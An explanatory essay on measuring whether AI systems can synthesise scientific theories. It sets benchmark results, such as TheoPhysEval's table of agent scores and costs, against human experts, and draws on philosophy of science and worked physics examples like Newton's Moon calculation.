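# Testing whether AI can synthesise scientific theories, and comparing the results with human experts

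## What is being measured, and why human experts are the yardstick

Theory synthesis is the combining of two or more scientific theories, or bodies of evidence, into one account that entails what was right in each and adds something new. The best-known unfinished case in physics is combining general relativity, which describes gravity and large objects, with quantum mechanics, which describes matter and energy at very small scales. No accepted theory covers both. Linguists face a comparable job when they work out the structure of several languages and look for one description that covers them all. Researchers test whether AI systems can do this kind of work, and how well they do it compared with human experts. Most of the evidence comes from theoretical physics and linguistics. Human experts write the questions, mark many of the answers and, less often than one would hope, take the tests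 themselves.

### Facts, calculations and theories

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts with each orbit. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that it shifted about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and in 1915 Einstein derived this excess from general relativity. The excess is a fact, Einstein's derivation is a calculation, and general relativity is a theory, because it is a general account of gravity from which the excess and much else follow.

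The number came out without any adjustment to make it fit, but astronomers had known it for decades, so physicists also wanted a prediction. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a theoretical physicist's commentary, recalls that general relativity implied starlight passing near the Sun should bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, and that Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues observed an eclipse in 1919 to check. A theory can be mathematically sound and still be wrong about the universe, so physicists speak of testing theories rather than proving them.

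Language has the same division between facts, calculations and theory on a smaller scale. It is a fact that English speakers end *cats* with an s sound and *dogs* with a z sound. Using the rule behind these endings to work out the ending of a made-up noun like *wug* is a small calculation. The rule, which is a piece of theory, is that the ending matches the sound before it in whether the vocal cords vibrate. It is useful because it also covers the past-tense endings of *walked* and *hugged*, which belong to a different part of the grammar.

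Nearly all of the physics tests that AI systems now pass are tests of calculation, which comes late in research. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research problems, point out that somebody must first construct a theory, ask the right questions of it, and make those questions definite enough to compute. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, gives a good example of this earlier work. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange regularity in how confined electrons conduct electricity in a strong magnetic field. No computer could solve the equations for a vast number of strongly interacting electrons, so Laughlin guessed a formula for their joint state that had the right symmetry and the right behaviour in limiting cases. The guess was correct and won him a Nobel Prize. A test that supplies Laughlin's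 formula and asks for its consequences measures calculation but not the ability to find such a formula.

### The vocabulary of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that different systems can be compared. Some benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, which have a known correct answer. In one problem from the benchmark PHYBench, three identical balls of weight $P$ sit touching on a smooth table with a rope around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope, which is $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. Even checkable tasks can be marked wrongly. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit led from Yale University, found that the automatic grader had given a model zero on this problem because the answer key had the same quantity written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

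An open-ended task has no single correct answer, so someone has to judge the quality of the response. Examples include proposing a theory of what happens to gravity inside a black hole and explaining why four given languages order their words as they do. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) lists mathematical correctness, physical plausibility, clarity, novelty, specificity and candour about limitations as aspects of quality, and doubts that a single score can capture them all.

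Qualified judges are scarce, so test builders often use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and four model judges grade the submissions without reference solutions. The best result, 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is therefore a *judged* solve rate, which is useful but may not match the share of problems actually solved.

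GPT-6 Astra by itself is a model, which takes in text and produces text. Combined with Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model run code and use other tools, it forms an agent. The surrounding software is called the harness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) concede that crediting a model with whatever its harness adds is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They recommend testing the whole system anyway, because developers often keep the inner workings private and a score for the bare model would not show how the system performs in use. This choice also affects the human side of the comparison, since if the agent has a search engine and a computer algebra program, the physicists should have them too.

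Contamination is the presence of test answers, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data or in what it can find by searching. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to prove the no-cloning theorem, which states that no process can copy an arbitrary quantum state. The proof is in standard textbooks, so a correct answer shows mainly that the agent can retrieve and restate it. An unsolved problem has no solution to leak, but it may also have no answer key. Abram calls both options uncomfortable. One alternative is to use problems that an expert has solved but not published, although this limits the test to the unpublished solutions that experts happen to have. Another is to generate problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify.

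The same system often gives different answers to the same question, so some scores take repeated attempts into account. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a system that is right half the time on a question has a pass@4 of 94%. Real attempts are less independent. Ansari and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark, after experts had removed the faulty ones. The model was right on 78.7% of single attempts (they write this average as mean@4) and had a pass@4 of 91.4%. If every question had been equally hard for it, the formula would have given 99.8%. The actual figure is lower because the model misses some questions nearly every time.

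Whether to quote the score for a single attempt or for the best of several depends on whether anyone can identify the good attempt. In mathematics, a proof checker sometimes can. If a physicist submits four answers and gets credit if any of them is right, that score isn't comparable with the scores of physicists who submit only one.

### What gives a score its meaning

*Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) uses the example of a programmer who scores 38 on a debugging test to show that a number conveys little by itself. We could interpret the score if we knew that 38 means the programmer can open the debugging tool but do nothing more, or that the average developer scores 42, or 400. A score is criterion-referenced when it is read against a fixed description of what a person with that score can do, as in a driving test, where the result doesn't depend on how other candidates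 drove. It is norm-referenced when it is read against the scores of other test-takers, as with an IQ of 130, which would mean nothing if only one person had ever taken the test.

There is a decent case for judging AI systems against fixed standards. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that norm-referenced measures need a stable population, which AI lacks because only a few leading models exist at any time and the frontier keeps moving. A claim that a system is "better than most models" goes out of date within months. But the paper also acknowledges that criterion-referenced measures require a much better understanding of the property being measured, and we lack that understanding for theory synthesis. Nobody can specify in advance what a good enough theory of quantum gravity would contain. Observation eventually provides a fixed standard, but the experiments that would decide the question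 for quantum gravity do not exist, and evaluators can't wait decades for the results.

So evaluators compare AI systems with people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes combining fixed scales of how demanding each task is with reference points drawn from a human population rather than a population of language models. Burnell and colleagues suggest the simpler method of giving a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions and reporting what percentage of them the system outperforms.

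Their sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, in representative proportions. That is sensible for testing memory or attention, but it would be close to useless for theory synthesis. Most adults would score near zero on a problem in quantum field theory, so outscoring them would not show how good a system is. Experts serve as the yardstick mainly because they are the only people who can do the task at all. They are a somewhat awkward yardstick, because they are few and their knowledge is narrow. A specialist in one area of physics may not understand the vocabulary of a question from another. And where a system surpasses the experts, they can no longer tell by how much.

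Whether a system has reached "human level" depends on which people it is compared with and the conditions they work under. GPQA is a test of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Abram reports that people with doctorates in other subjects score around 34% on it with free use of the web, while specialists in the subject reach 65–74%. A system that scores 50% would fall between the two groups. Time limits also affect the comparison. In PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce published machine-learning research, a baseline of people with machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4%, against 21.0% for the best agent at the time of release, but the people had 48 hours and might well have lost if they had been given only two.

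Reporting guidelines have started to require these details. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating benchmarks, gives full marks for human performance only if the benchmark explains how its makers measured it. It also includes a question about whether the group was average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, goes further by requiring developers who call their human baseline "expert" to state the participants' field and their education or professional experience. Readers can check a claim of "human level" only if it names the humans, the task and the conditions.

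### Better than before, better than people, new to science

Announcements about AI and science tend to conflate three claims: that a system outscores earlier systems, that it outscores people, and that it has produced something new to science. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true without the others.

Progress over time is harder to measure than it looks. In February 2025 *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that its research-level problems remained "mostly unsolved"; twenty months later Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval. Because these are different tests, the results show improvement but not how much. Even on one benchmark, a score can rise without any change in the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, was 32.3% on 70 questions. Ansari and colleagues had experts derive new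 reference answers, repair faulty questions and mark the answers by a different procedure, and the same model scored 87.5% on the 54 questions they kept.

Showing that an AI system outperforms people requires human scores for comparison. Chandra and colleagues write that some frontier models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers" in concrete calculation, but their evidence about humans consists of estimates of how long an expert would need, not scores from a group of physicists who worked through the problems. They may still be right, since no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

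A test with an answer key can't show novelty, because somebody already had the answer, so the evidence has to come from research. Early in 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger took a stubborn conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, to OpenAI. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), a public version of ChatGPT proposed the answer and an internal version proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week going through the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. The result was new to science, though people had chosen the problem because they understood it well enough to pose it clearly. It is unclear whether they could have solved it without AI. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," Strominger said, but he also said they might never have got it.

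A result can also be new without containing a new idea. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had computed the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Physicists use amplitudes to calculate the probabilities of a collision's outcomes, and each additional loop makes the calculation more precise but far more laborious. Lance Dixon, a specialist, had techniques to validate the answer. *Some HEP-TH News*, a blog post on the announcement, observes that Claude appears to have used known methods throughout. Claude did a hard calculation that nobody had done before, but it worked within a theory that people had built. A test of theory synthesis therefore has to measure more than novelty.

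### Where matters stood in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the best agents were nearly perfect on well-posed physics calculations, but there was no agreed test of theory building. Ansari and colleagues set agents several open problems in theoretical physics, found that they fully solved none, and called for a new style of benchmark. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind TheoPhysEval, said in Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that one can keep asking systems about open research, "But that's not an evaluation." Claims of large theoretical advances appeared anyway. OpenAI announced a proof that certain quantum field theories exist as rigorous mathematics, and *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a hostile blog post, criticised the press release for leaving unclear what the company had proved. In November, Chandrasekaran's *An algebraic quantization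 of gravity from the null cone* (2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity developed with Astra's help. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reported that other researchers promptly disputed it. Huxiu's overview of 4 December, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), found no major physics discovery yet that an AI system had led. *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi from about the same time, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so all the OpenAI scores above come from older models.

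## Defining theory synthesis so that it can be tested

People use "combining" two theories loosely to mean several different things, so an evaluator has to decide which of them the system must do and what it must produce. The list below divides the ability into five grades and illustrates each with an example from the seventeenth century, when Newton joined Galileo's law that everything near the ground falls with the same constant acceleration to Kepler's three laws, which describe the shapes and timings of the planets' orbits.

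1. Summarise what several theories claim. The output is a statement of Galileo's law and Kepler's laws, with the range in which each applies. Anyone with the originals can check it.
2. Reconcile conflicting evidence. Suppose two surveys disagree about the size of the Earth. The output is a verdict on which survey went wrong, with a reason that doesn't depend on the answer one was hoping for.
3. Carry a method from one theory to another. Newton treated a planet as a body that the Sun keeps pulling off a straight path, and the same treatment works for a moon circling a planet. The output is a worked result in the new setting, with a note of what had to change.
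4. Derive how one theory follows from another in a limit. The output is a derivation of Galileo's law from Newton's for short drops, with the size of the error.
5. Propose a theory that entails both and predicts something that neither did. The output is the theory itself, stated precisely enough for other people to calculate from it.

Only the last of these is theory synthesis in the full sense. The others are still worth testing because they take much less work to mark, and because a failure at one of them shows where a system goes wrong. A system that manages one grade may still fail at others that look easier.

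Failures to adapt a method to a new setting can be quite easy to see. The natural way to solve a black hole problem set by Chandra and colleagues is to find a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime and redo it for four dimensions. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the agents, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, without noticing which parts of the method depended on the number of dimensions.

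When one theory is derived from another in a limit, physicists and philosophers use the word "reduce" in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that philosophers say the old theory reduces to the new one, while physicists say the new one reduces to the old in some limit. *Theories between theories* (Batterman 1995) gives special relativity as an example of the physicists' usage, because it becomes Newtonian mechanics as $(v/c)^2$ goes to zero, where $v$ is a body's speed and $c$ the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is only about 0.75% too low.

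The old theory can hardly ever be derived exactly from the new one. By Newton's law, gravity at a height $h$ above the ground is roughly $g(1-2h/R)$, where $g$ is its value at the surface and $R$ is the Earth's radius. By Galileo's law, it doesn't vary with height at all. The two laws therefore contradict each other, but over a 100-metre tower the difference is only about 0.003%. To allow for such differences, the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner required the new theory to imply a corrected version of the old one, and to explain why the old one was wrong and why it still worked so well. His conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, would make a good marking scheme. Contamination is a serious problem, though, because textbooks contain the famous derivations.

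### What a successful theory has to do

A theory should get the top grade only if it is consistent, recovers the established results of both predecessors, makes new predictions, and uses fewer independent assumptions than the two theories did separately.

Consistency comes first because, in standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a theory that contradicts itself "recovers" any result. The requirement applies only within the new theory. If the new theory also had to be consistent with the old ones, Newton's would have failed because it contradicts Galileo's.

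In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of recovery. He required derivability, meaning that the laws of the old theory follow logically from the new theory and some auxiliary assumptions. He also required connectability, meaning that if the old theory uses a term the new one lacks, a "bridge law" links that term to the new theory's vocabulary. For example, thermodynamics uses the term "temperature", so deriving its laws from a theory of molecules requires a statement of what temperature is in terms of molecular motion.

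A weaker requirement would be that the new theory explains every observation that the old one explained. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed roughly this in 1956, adding that the new theory should have greater power to predict a wide range of phenomena from few data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that matching the observations does not explain why the old theory succeeded, and so does not justify continuing to use it. The objection applies to AI systems because some of them are very good at reproducing data. A program could predict every planetary position and the fall of every stone without showing that one law governs both.

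Recovery is a practical test because an evaluator can apply it early, and a proposal that doesn't pass has failed. For example, anyone who proposes a theory of quantum gravity should be able to derive from it ordinary gravity at large scales and ordinary quantum physics where gravity is negligible.

Consistency and recovery are easy to satisfy together. Joining Galileo's law for falling bodies to Kepler's laws for planets with the word "and" produces a statement that entails both and contradicts neither. Hempel and Oppenheim also noticed in 1948 that one can derive any law from the conjunction of itself with another law, and that such a derivation explains nothing.

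Kitcher's (1989) *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* offers a way to rule this out by counting patterns of argument. A pattern is a template for a derivation, with blanks for the particular case and instructions for filling them. Newton's template derives the motion of bodies from the forces on them, and it works for stones, planets and tides. On this account, the best system of beliefs derives the most conclusions using the fewest patterns. Joining two laws with "and" doesn't reduce the number of patterns.

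Kitcher also requires the patterns to be stringent, meaning that they must restrict what can fill the blanks. Otherwise a single template, such as "this happened because the laws of nature required it", would cover every conclusion and rank best. He offers no general rule for trading off the number of patterns, their stringency and the number of conclusions, and he accepts that some comparisons may have no determinate answer. Two experts marking the same proposed theory could therefore disagree without either being wrong.

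The best source on new predictions is William Whewell, the Cambridge philosopher and historian of science, who in the 1840s distinguished between predicting more facts of the same kind and predicting facts of a different kind. Ancient astronomers, who modelled the planets' motions as circles upon circles, predicted eclipses correctly from a false theory. So success with facts of the same kind shows that a theory is useful and perhaps partly true. Whewell thought the evidence was much stronger when a theory built for one class of facts also explained another class that nobody had in mind. He called this the consilience of inductions. One of his examples is the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which Newton explained by the pull of the Sun and Moon on the Earth's equatorial bulge. The law of gravity had come from the motions of the heavenly bodies, and nobody had adjusted it to explain the wobble.

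The argument is that such agreement would be too great a coincidence if the theory were false. Coko notes that in the nineteenth century, the evidence people valued most for a hypothesis was facts that had played no role in forming it. That condition is hard to check for a language model, because its training data may include almost any published fact. An evaluator who wants evidence of consilience needs facts that were unpublished when the model's training ended.

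Whewell saw simplicity as closely related. In *Novum Organon Renovatum* he argues that true theories grow simpler as they cover more ground, while false ones need a new supposition for each new class of facts. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. When they weighed the products and found them heavier, some concluded that phlogiston must have negative weight. A marker can count how many such additions a proposed theory needs.

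But he went too far in claiming that no consilient theory had ever turned out false. His two favourite examples were Newtonian gravity and the theory of light as waves in an ether. General relativity has since replaced the first, and physicists have abandoned the ether. Evaluators should therefore treat consilience as good evidence that a theory contains a lot of truth, but not as proof that all of it is true.

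### Unifying without explaining

All of this assumes that a theory that unifies also explains, which Morrison (2000) denies in *Unifying Scientific Theories*. She argues that the mechanisms that let physicists unify theories differ from those that explain how or why phenomena behave as they do. Her case studies include James Clerk Maxwell, who in the 1860s brought electricity, magnetism and light under one set of equations. Maxwell believed that a mechanical ether carried electromagnetic waves, but he thought the evidence too weak to say what kind of ether. His unification succeeded without the explanation that he and his contemporaries wanted. Unification also wasn't enough to get the theory accepted, which happened only after Heinrich Hertz detected electromagnetic waves in experiments in 1887.

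*Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), a review of Morrison's book in the journal *Erkenntnis*, argues that she equivocates between two meanings of "explain". Maxwell didn't explain light if an explanation has to describe a mechanism, but he did if it is enough to show that apparently separate phenomena are of one kind. The review adds that nobody supposed unification was sufficient for accepting a theory. Physicists have had supersymmetric theories, which would unify several forces, for almost as long as they have had the standard model of particle physics, but they have not accepted them because independent evidence is missing.

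I think the reply largely succeeds against Morrison's general claim, but her distinction is still useful for building a test. She distinguishes unification that shows two phenomena to be the same kind of thing from unification that only puts them in a common framework. Maxwell's equations relate the electric and magnetic fields but keep them as separate quantities. Einstein showed in 1905 that how much of a field is electric and how much is magnetic depends on the observer's motion. A marking scheme for theory synthesis should record which kind of unification a proposal achieves and score any account of mechanism separately.

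### The Moon test

Newton claimed that the force that pulls a stone to the ground also holds the Moon in its orbit, and that it weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. Checking this takes only a few lines of calculation.

The Moon is about 384,400 km away and circles the Earth every 27.3 days, or $2.36\times10^6$ seconds. A body moving in a circle of radius $r$ with period $T$ accelerates towards the centre at $4\pi^2r/T^2$, so for the Moon

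$$a=\frac{4\pi^2\times 3.844\times10^{8}}{(2.36\times10^{6})^2}\approx 0.00272\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

A stone at the surface, one Earth radius from the centre, accelerates at 9.81 m/s². The Moon is 60.3 Earth radii from the centre. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, its strength there should be

$$\frac{9.81}{60.3^2}\approx 0.00270\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The two figures agree to within about 1%. Most of the difference comes from the Moon's own pull on the Earth, which this calculation leaves out. The Moon has about 1/81 of the Earth's mass, and including its pull raises the second figure to 0.00273. Including the Sun's pull then lowers it to about 0.00272. In Newton's theory all matter attracts all other matter, so neither correction needs a new assumption, which is what Whewell expected of a true theory.

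Newton's first attempt failed. The Moon should fall about 16 feet from a straight path in one minute, as far as a stone falls in one second. Whewell recounts that Newton got 13 feet, took this as a disproof and put the idea aside. (Whewell's text has the Moon falling this distance "every second", which must be a slip.) According to the usual account, Newton had used too small a figure for the size of the Earth, and so for the Moon's orbit, and a better survey later removed the discrepancy. Whewell admired him for giving up a theory that disagreed with the facts. But the theory was correct and the discrepancy came from bad data, so a test that rewarded systems simply for dropping a hypothesis at the first mismatch would also reward them for abandoning correct theories.

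Of the four criteria, the Moon check does best on fewer assumptions. Before Newton, the accelerations of a falling stone and of the Moon were two unrelated numbers, but his theory lets us calculate the second from the first and a ratio of distances.

This check meets the recovery requirement only partly. It recovers Galileo's law as a close approximation, but it treats the Moon's orbit as a circle and does not cover Kepler's ellipses, which Newton had to derive separately. It also does not test consistency, because two numbers can agree within a theory that contradicts itself elsewhere.

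As with Mercury's orbit, astronomers already knew the figures, so strictly this check isn't a new prediction either. It can show that the theory fits a fact without adjustment, but even this depends on where the inverse square came from. If Newton had let gravity weaken as some unknown power of distance and then chosen the power to fit the Moon, he would have got 1.998, but some power would have fitted whatever the Moon did. Instead, the inverse square comes from Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Putting this into the formula for circular motion gives an acceleration that falls off as $1/r^2$. The planets therefore give the power and the stone gives the strength, which leaves nothing to adjust to fit the Moon. A test against something nobody had yet seen came later, with the comet that Edmond Halley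 expected back around the end of 1758.

Whenever an AI-generated theory matches known data, an evaluator needs to know whether the system had used those data before it settled on the theory. The final write-up alone doesn't show that.

### Four stages, and what most tests measure

The Moon example also has the four stages of theoretical work that Chandra and colleagues distinguish. The theory is that gravity is universal and follows an inverse-square law. The question is whether gravity reaches the Moon. Turning that question into a calculation requires seeing that treating the orbit as a circle and comparing two accelerations will answer it. The remaining calculation is simple arithmetic.

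If we set that arithmetic as a test, nearly everyone who knew the formulas would pass, and we would learn nothing about who could have done what Newton did. Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can fall short because it covers too little of the ability, as this one does, or because something else produces the score. For example, a system that has memorised the relevant papers may appear to be applying a method to a new problem when it is mostly recalling what they say. Chandra and colleagues found that the leading agents lost little accuracy without web search, and they infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

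Most physics benchmarks stay at the last stage because they need an answer key. Chandra and colleagues asked their contributors for problems with known solutions that were easy to verify and hard to guess. Many contributors took a result from one of their own recent papers and changed some parameters. Another contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, would turn into light inside an ordinary solid. The final version specified an idealised material, gave values for the particle's speed and other quantities, and asked for two numbers, so that a program could mark the answer. Each addition made the marking more reliable but took a decision away from the agent. The researchers say that their problems don't require great originality or the ability to construct new theories.

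The one problem that none of their agents solved required working backwards from a given curve to a differential equation that would produce it. That is a small version of what a theorist does with data. The result is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single problem whose solution depends partly on a play on the question's wording.

A near-perfect score on tests like these is therefore not evidence that a system can build theories, but a poor score would be evidence against it. A system that can't calculate reliably would struggle to check any theory it proposed.

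### Can anyone test taste?

Many physicists think that the earlier stages depend on taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on and which ideas are promising. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, John Sous, of the Yale audit, calls building a model for something confusing a "very artistic" process. Chandra and colleagues report that agents asked for new problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They also find agents poor at giving up on a problem that is too hard and picking an easier one that is just as interesting, as good researchers do all the time. They say that they can't quantify any of this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. The view has a long history. Whewell thought that an art of discovery was impossible, because every step needs invention, sagacity and genius, "elements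 which no art can give."

Good taste may be testable even if nobody can write down rules for it, because we can check how well someone's choices turn out. An evaluator could give a system and a group of physicists the same forty open problems, ask each to pick the five they would spend the next year on, and later count how many of those picks led to results. A quicker test uses a single project. The system sees ten possible calculations, can run only three, and is scored on whether those three settle the question.

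The evaluator would have to record the choices in advance. Whewell pointed out that discoverers make many wrong guesses and that most are soon forgotten, leaving only the successful hypothesis in memory. Anyone who judged a system by the good ideas its users remembered would similarly overlook its failures. There would also have to be enough choices to average out luck, and people with equal information would have to face the same choices, since a success rate of two in five means little unless we know how physicists would have done.

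A harder problem is that the success of a choice depends on what everyone else does. A topic that many physicists work on is more likely to yield results, so a system could score well by choosing popular topics. Large theoretical choices also take a very long time to evaluate. Supersymmetry has attracted many able physicists since the 1970s and still lacks experimental support, but that doesn't show that choosing to work on it in 1980 was bad judgement. Tests of this sort are therefore most practical for choices whose results arrive within months, such as which approximation to try or when to abandon an approach. These are smaller decisions than choosing a theory.

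## Research problems with checkable answers

A test of research calculation needs problems that would take a specialist time to solve, with unpublished answers that a program can mark. TheoPhysEval, which Chandra and colleagues released in October 2026, is a good case to study because they published every problem and mark.

### Choosing the problems

The organisers asked specialists to contribute problems related to current research. Each problem had to have a known solution that was easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The organisers also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon.

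These conditions exclude most of what physicists care about, because anyone with an important new result wants to publish it, and the organisers advised them to. The remaining problems are what the organisers call "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known technique to a new case. Supervisors often give such problems to students who are starting out. The 50 problems cover 11 themes, from fluid flow and competing microbes to quantum gravity. The mix of themes depends partly on whom the organisers knew and partly on which fields produce more hard calculations with definite answers.

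The organisers kept problems that AI systems could already solve. Discarding them would have made the test harder, but a test containing only problems that current systems fail to solve gives low scores by design and doesn't show how often a system would fail at ordinary research.

There was no guarantee that the problems and answers would stay secret. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, which may have leaked information to the companies that run those tools, and a solution to one problem appeared in a paper shortly after the evaluation. The problems and answers are now online, so a high score from a model trained later will be harder to interpret.

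### Turning a formula into a number

Many answers in physics are formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways, as the rope problem from PHYBench showed. A model judge could check whether two formulas are equivalent, but it would add errors of its own. Chandra and colleagues instead gave the agents numerical values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number. They included values for irrelevant quantities, so the list of inputs doesn't reveal which ones matter.

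One problem concerns a function that describes how particles scatter and must vanish when they bounce straight back. The agent has to derive what this implies for the function's coefficients $c_0, c_1, c_2, \dots$ in any number of dimensions and at every mass level. In the case that gets marked, the condition works out as

$$c_0-4c_1+10c_2-20c_3=0.$$

The prompt gives $c_0=7$, $c_1=-2$ and $c_2=5$, so $c_3=65/20=3.25$. The same reasoning applied to a second set of coefficients gives $26/27$. The agent then reports $108\times3.25+67\times26/27\approx415.52$, a number it would be very unlikely to guess. All five agents in the study gave the correct answer.

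Because of the conversion, an agent could pass without proving the general result. The prompt also asks for a one-page derivation that holds at every level, but the program marks only the final number, which needs just one level.

Ambiguous wording can also cause grading errors. After the final runs, the organisers found that two prompts left a convention open, and they accepted the conventions the agents had happened to choose. This was fair to those agents, but an agent tested later could be marked wrong for making another legitimate choice, so the organisers recommend checking such answers by hand.

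### The Page time problem, step by step

The black hole problem mentioned earlier is to find a Page time, which is when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising. The problem relies on a technique in which this entropy corresponds to the area of the smallest suitable surface in a spacetime with an extra dimension. There are two candidate surfaces. One runs from an edge, called the defect, to a membrane-like boundary, called a brane, and its area stays constant. The other runs from the defect on one side of the black hole's horizon to the defect on the other side, and its area grows with time. The growing surface is smaller at first, so the entropy rises until the two areas are equal, at the Page time.

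The prompt includes none of this explanation. It specifies two branes at an angle of $\pi/10$ from the vertical in a four-dimensional spacetime and names the two kinds of surface. The task is to find the time. A solver would take roughly these steps.

1. Work out what the question means, most easily by finding the paper that solved the same problem in five dimensions.
2. Rewrite that paper's equations for four dimensions. This is straightforward, but several terms change.
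3. Solve the equations numerically, since they have no exact solution. They are singular at the ends of the range, so an ordinary solver can't start there. The solver needs a series approximation to get a short distance away from the singular point. It then guesses an unknown starting value, integrates to the other end, sees how far it has missed and adjusts the guess. This is called a shooting method.
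4. Calculate the two areas and find the time at which they match.

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, solved the problem both with and without web search. Astra's successful attempt with search cost $1.78. The agents that used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged went wrong at step 2. Without web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the more basic mistake of calculating the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces.

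Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, qualified experts other than the original authors would have needed several days, and that only a few people had both the physics and numerical skills.

### Scores with and without the web

In what the organisers call the realistic track, agents could search the web and write and run programs. In the isolated track, they had the same local tools but no web search. The realistic track is the better guide to an agent's usefulness, since working physicists can consult the literature. The isolated track shows what an agent can do from memory and the supplied materials. Most problems had an eight-hour limit, and each agent attempted the whole set once per track.

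| Agent | Solved with web (of 50) | 95% interval | Solved without web | Cost with web | Cost without web |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 89–99.9% | 46 | $116 | $95 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 81–98% | 46 | $240 | $275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 53–80% | 31 | $95 | $90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 39–68% | 25 | $37 | $36 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 28–57% | 26 | $312 | $371 |

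The intervals are calculated from the scores with web search. The costs for GLM are list prices; the team paid $180 for a subscription that covered both tracks. On the realistic track, each correct answer cost about $2.40 with Astra, $5.20 with Opus and $1.40 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's low price is less useful because nearly half of its answers were wrong, and a physicist would have to find out which ones.

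The five agents solved a total of 177 problems with web access and 174 without it. Astra lost three without the web, wrongly declaring two of them impossible. GLM did better without the web, mainly because of four linked problems that involve building a program to calculate the electronic structure of a crystal. It passed all four without web access, but failed them all with access because of an early sign error.

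### What one run of fifty problems can establish

Astra's 98% is an estimate of how often it would succeed on problems like these, and 50 problems leave a fair amount of room for luck. The exact 95% interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its lower end is the rate $p$ at which a system would get 49 or more right only 2.5% of the time:

$$50p^{49}(1-p)+p^{50}=0.025,$$

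which gives about 89%. The upper end is the rate at which it would get 49 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. That condition is $1-p^{50}=0.025$, which gives about 99.9%. So the result is compatible with a system that fails one such problem in a thousand and with one that fails one in ten.

A two-sided sign test compares two agents using only the problems that exactly one of them solved. On the realistic track, Astra solved everything that Opus solved and three more. If the agents were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to favour either agent, so the chance that all three would favour the same one is $2\times(1/2)^3=0.25$. A p-value of 0.25 is weak evidence of a difference, so a single run doesn't show which agent is better.

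Even a perfect score would not have separated Astra from Opus by this statistical test. Opus solved 46 of the 50 problems, so Astra could have gained a lead of at most four, for a p-value of 0.125. Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least six differences, all in the same direction. This is a ceiling effect, because the problem set has too few problems that Opus can't solve. The comparison works much better for lower-scoring models. Opus solved everything that Gemini solved and 12 more, which would happen by luck about once in 2,000 times. DeepSeek's lead over GLM, 27 to 21, is less secure than it looks, because DeepSeek solved 11 problems that GLM missed and GLM solved five that DeepSeek missed ($p=0.21$).

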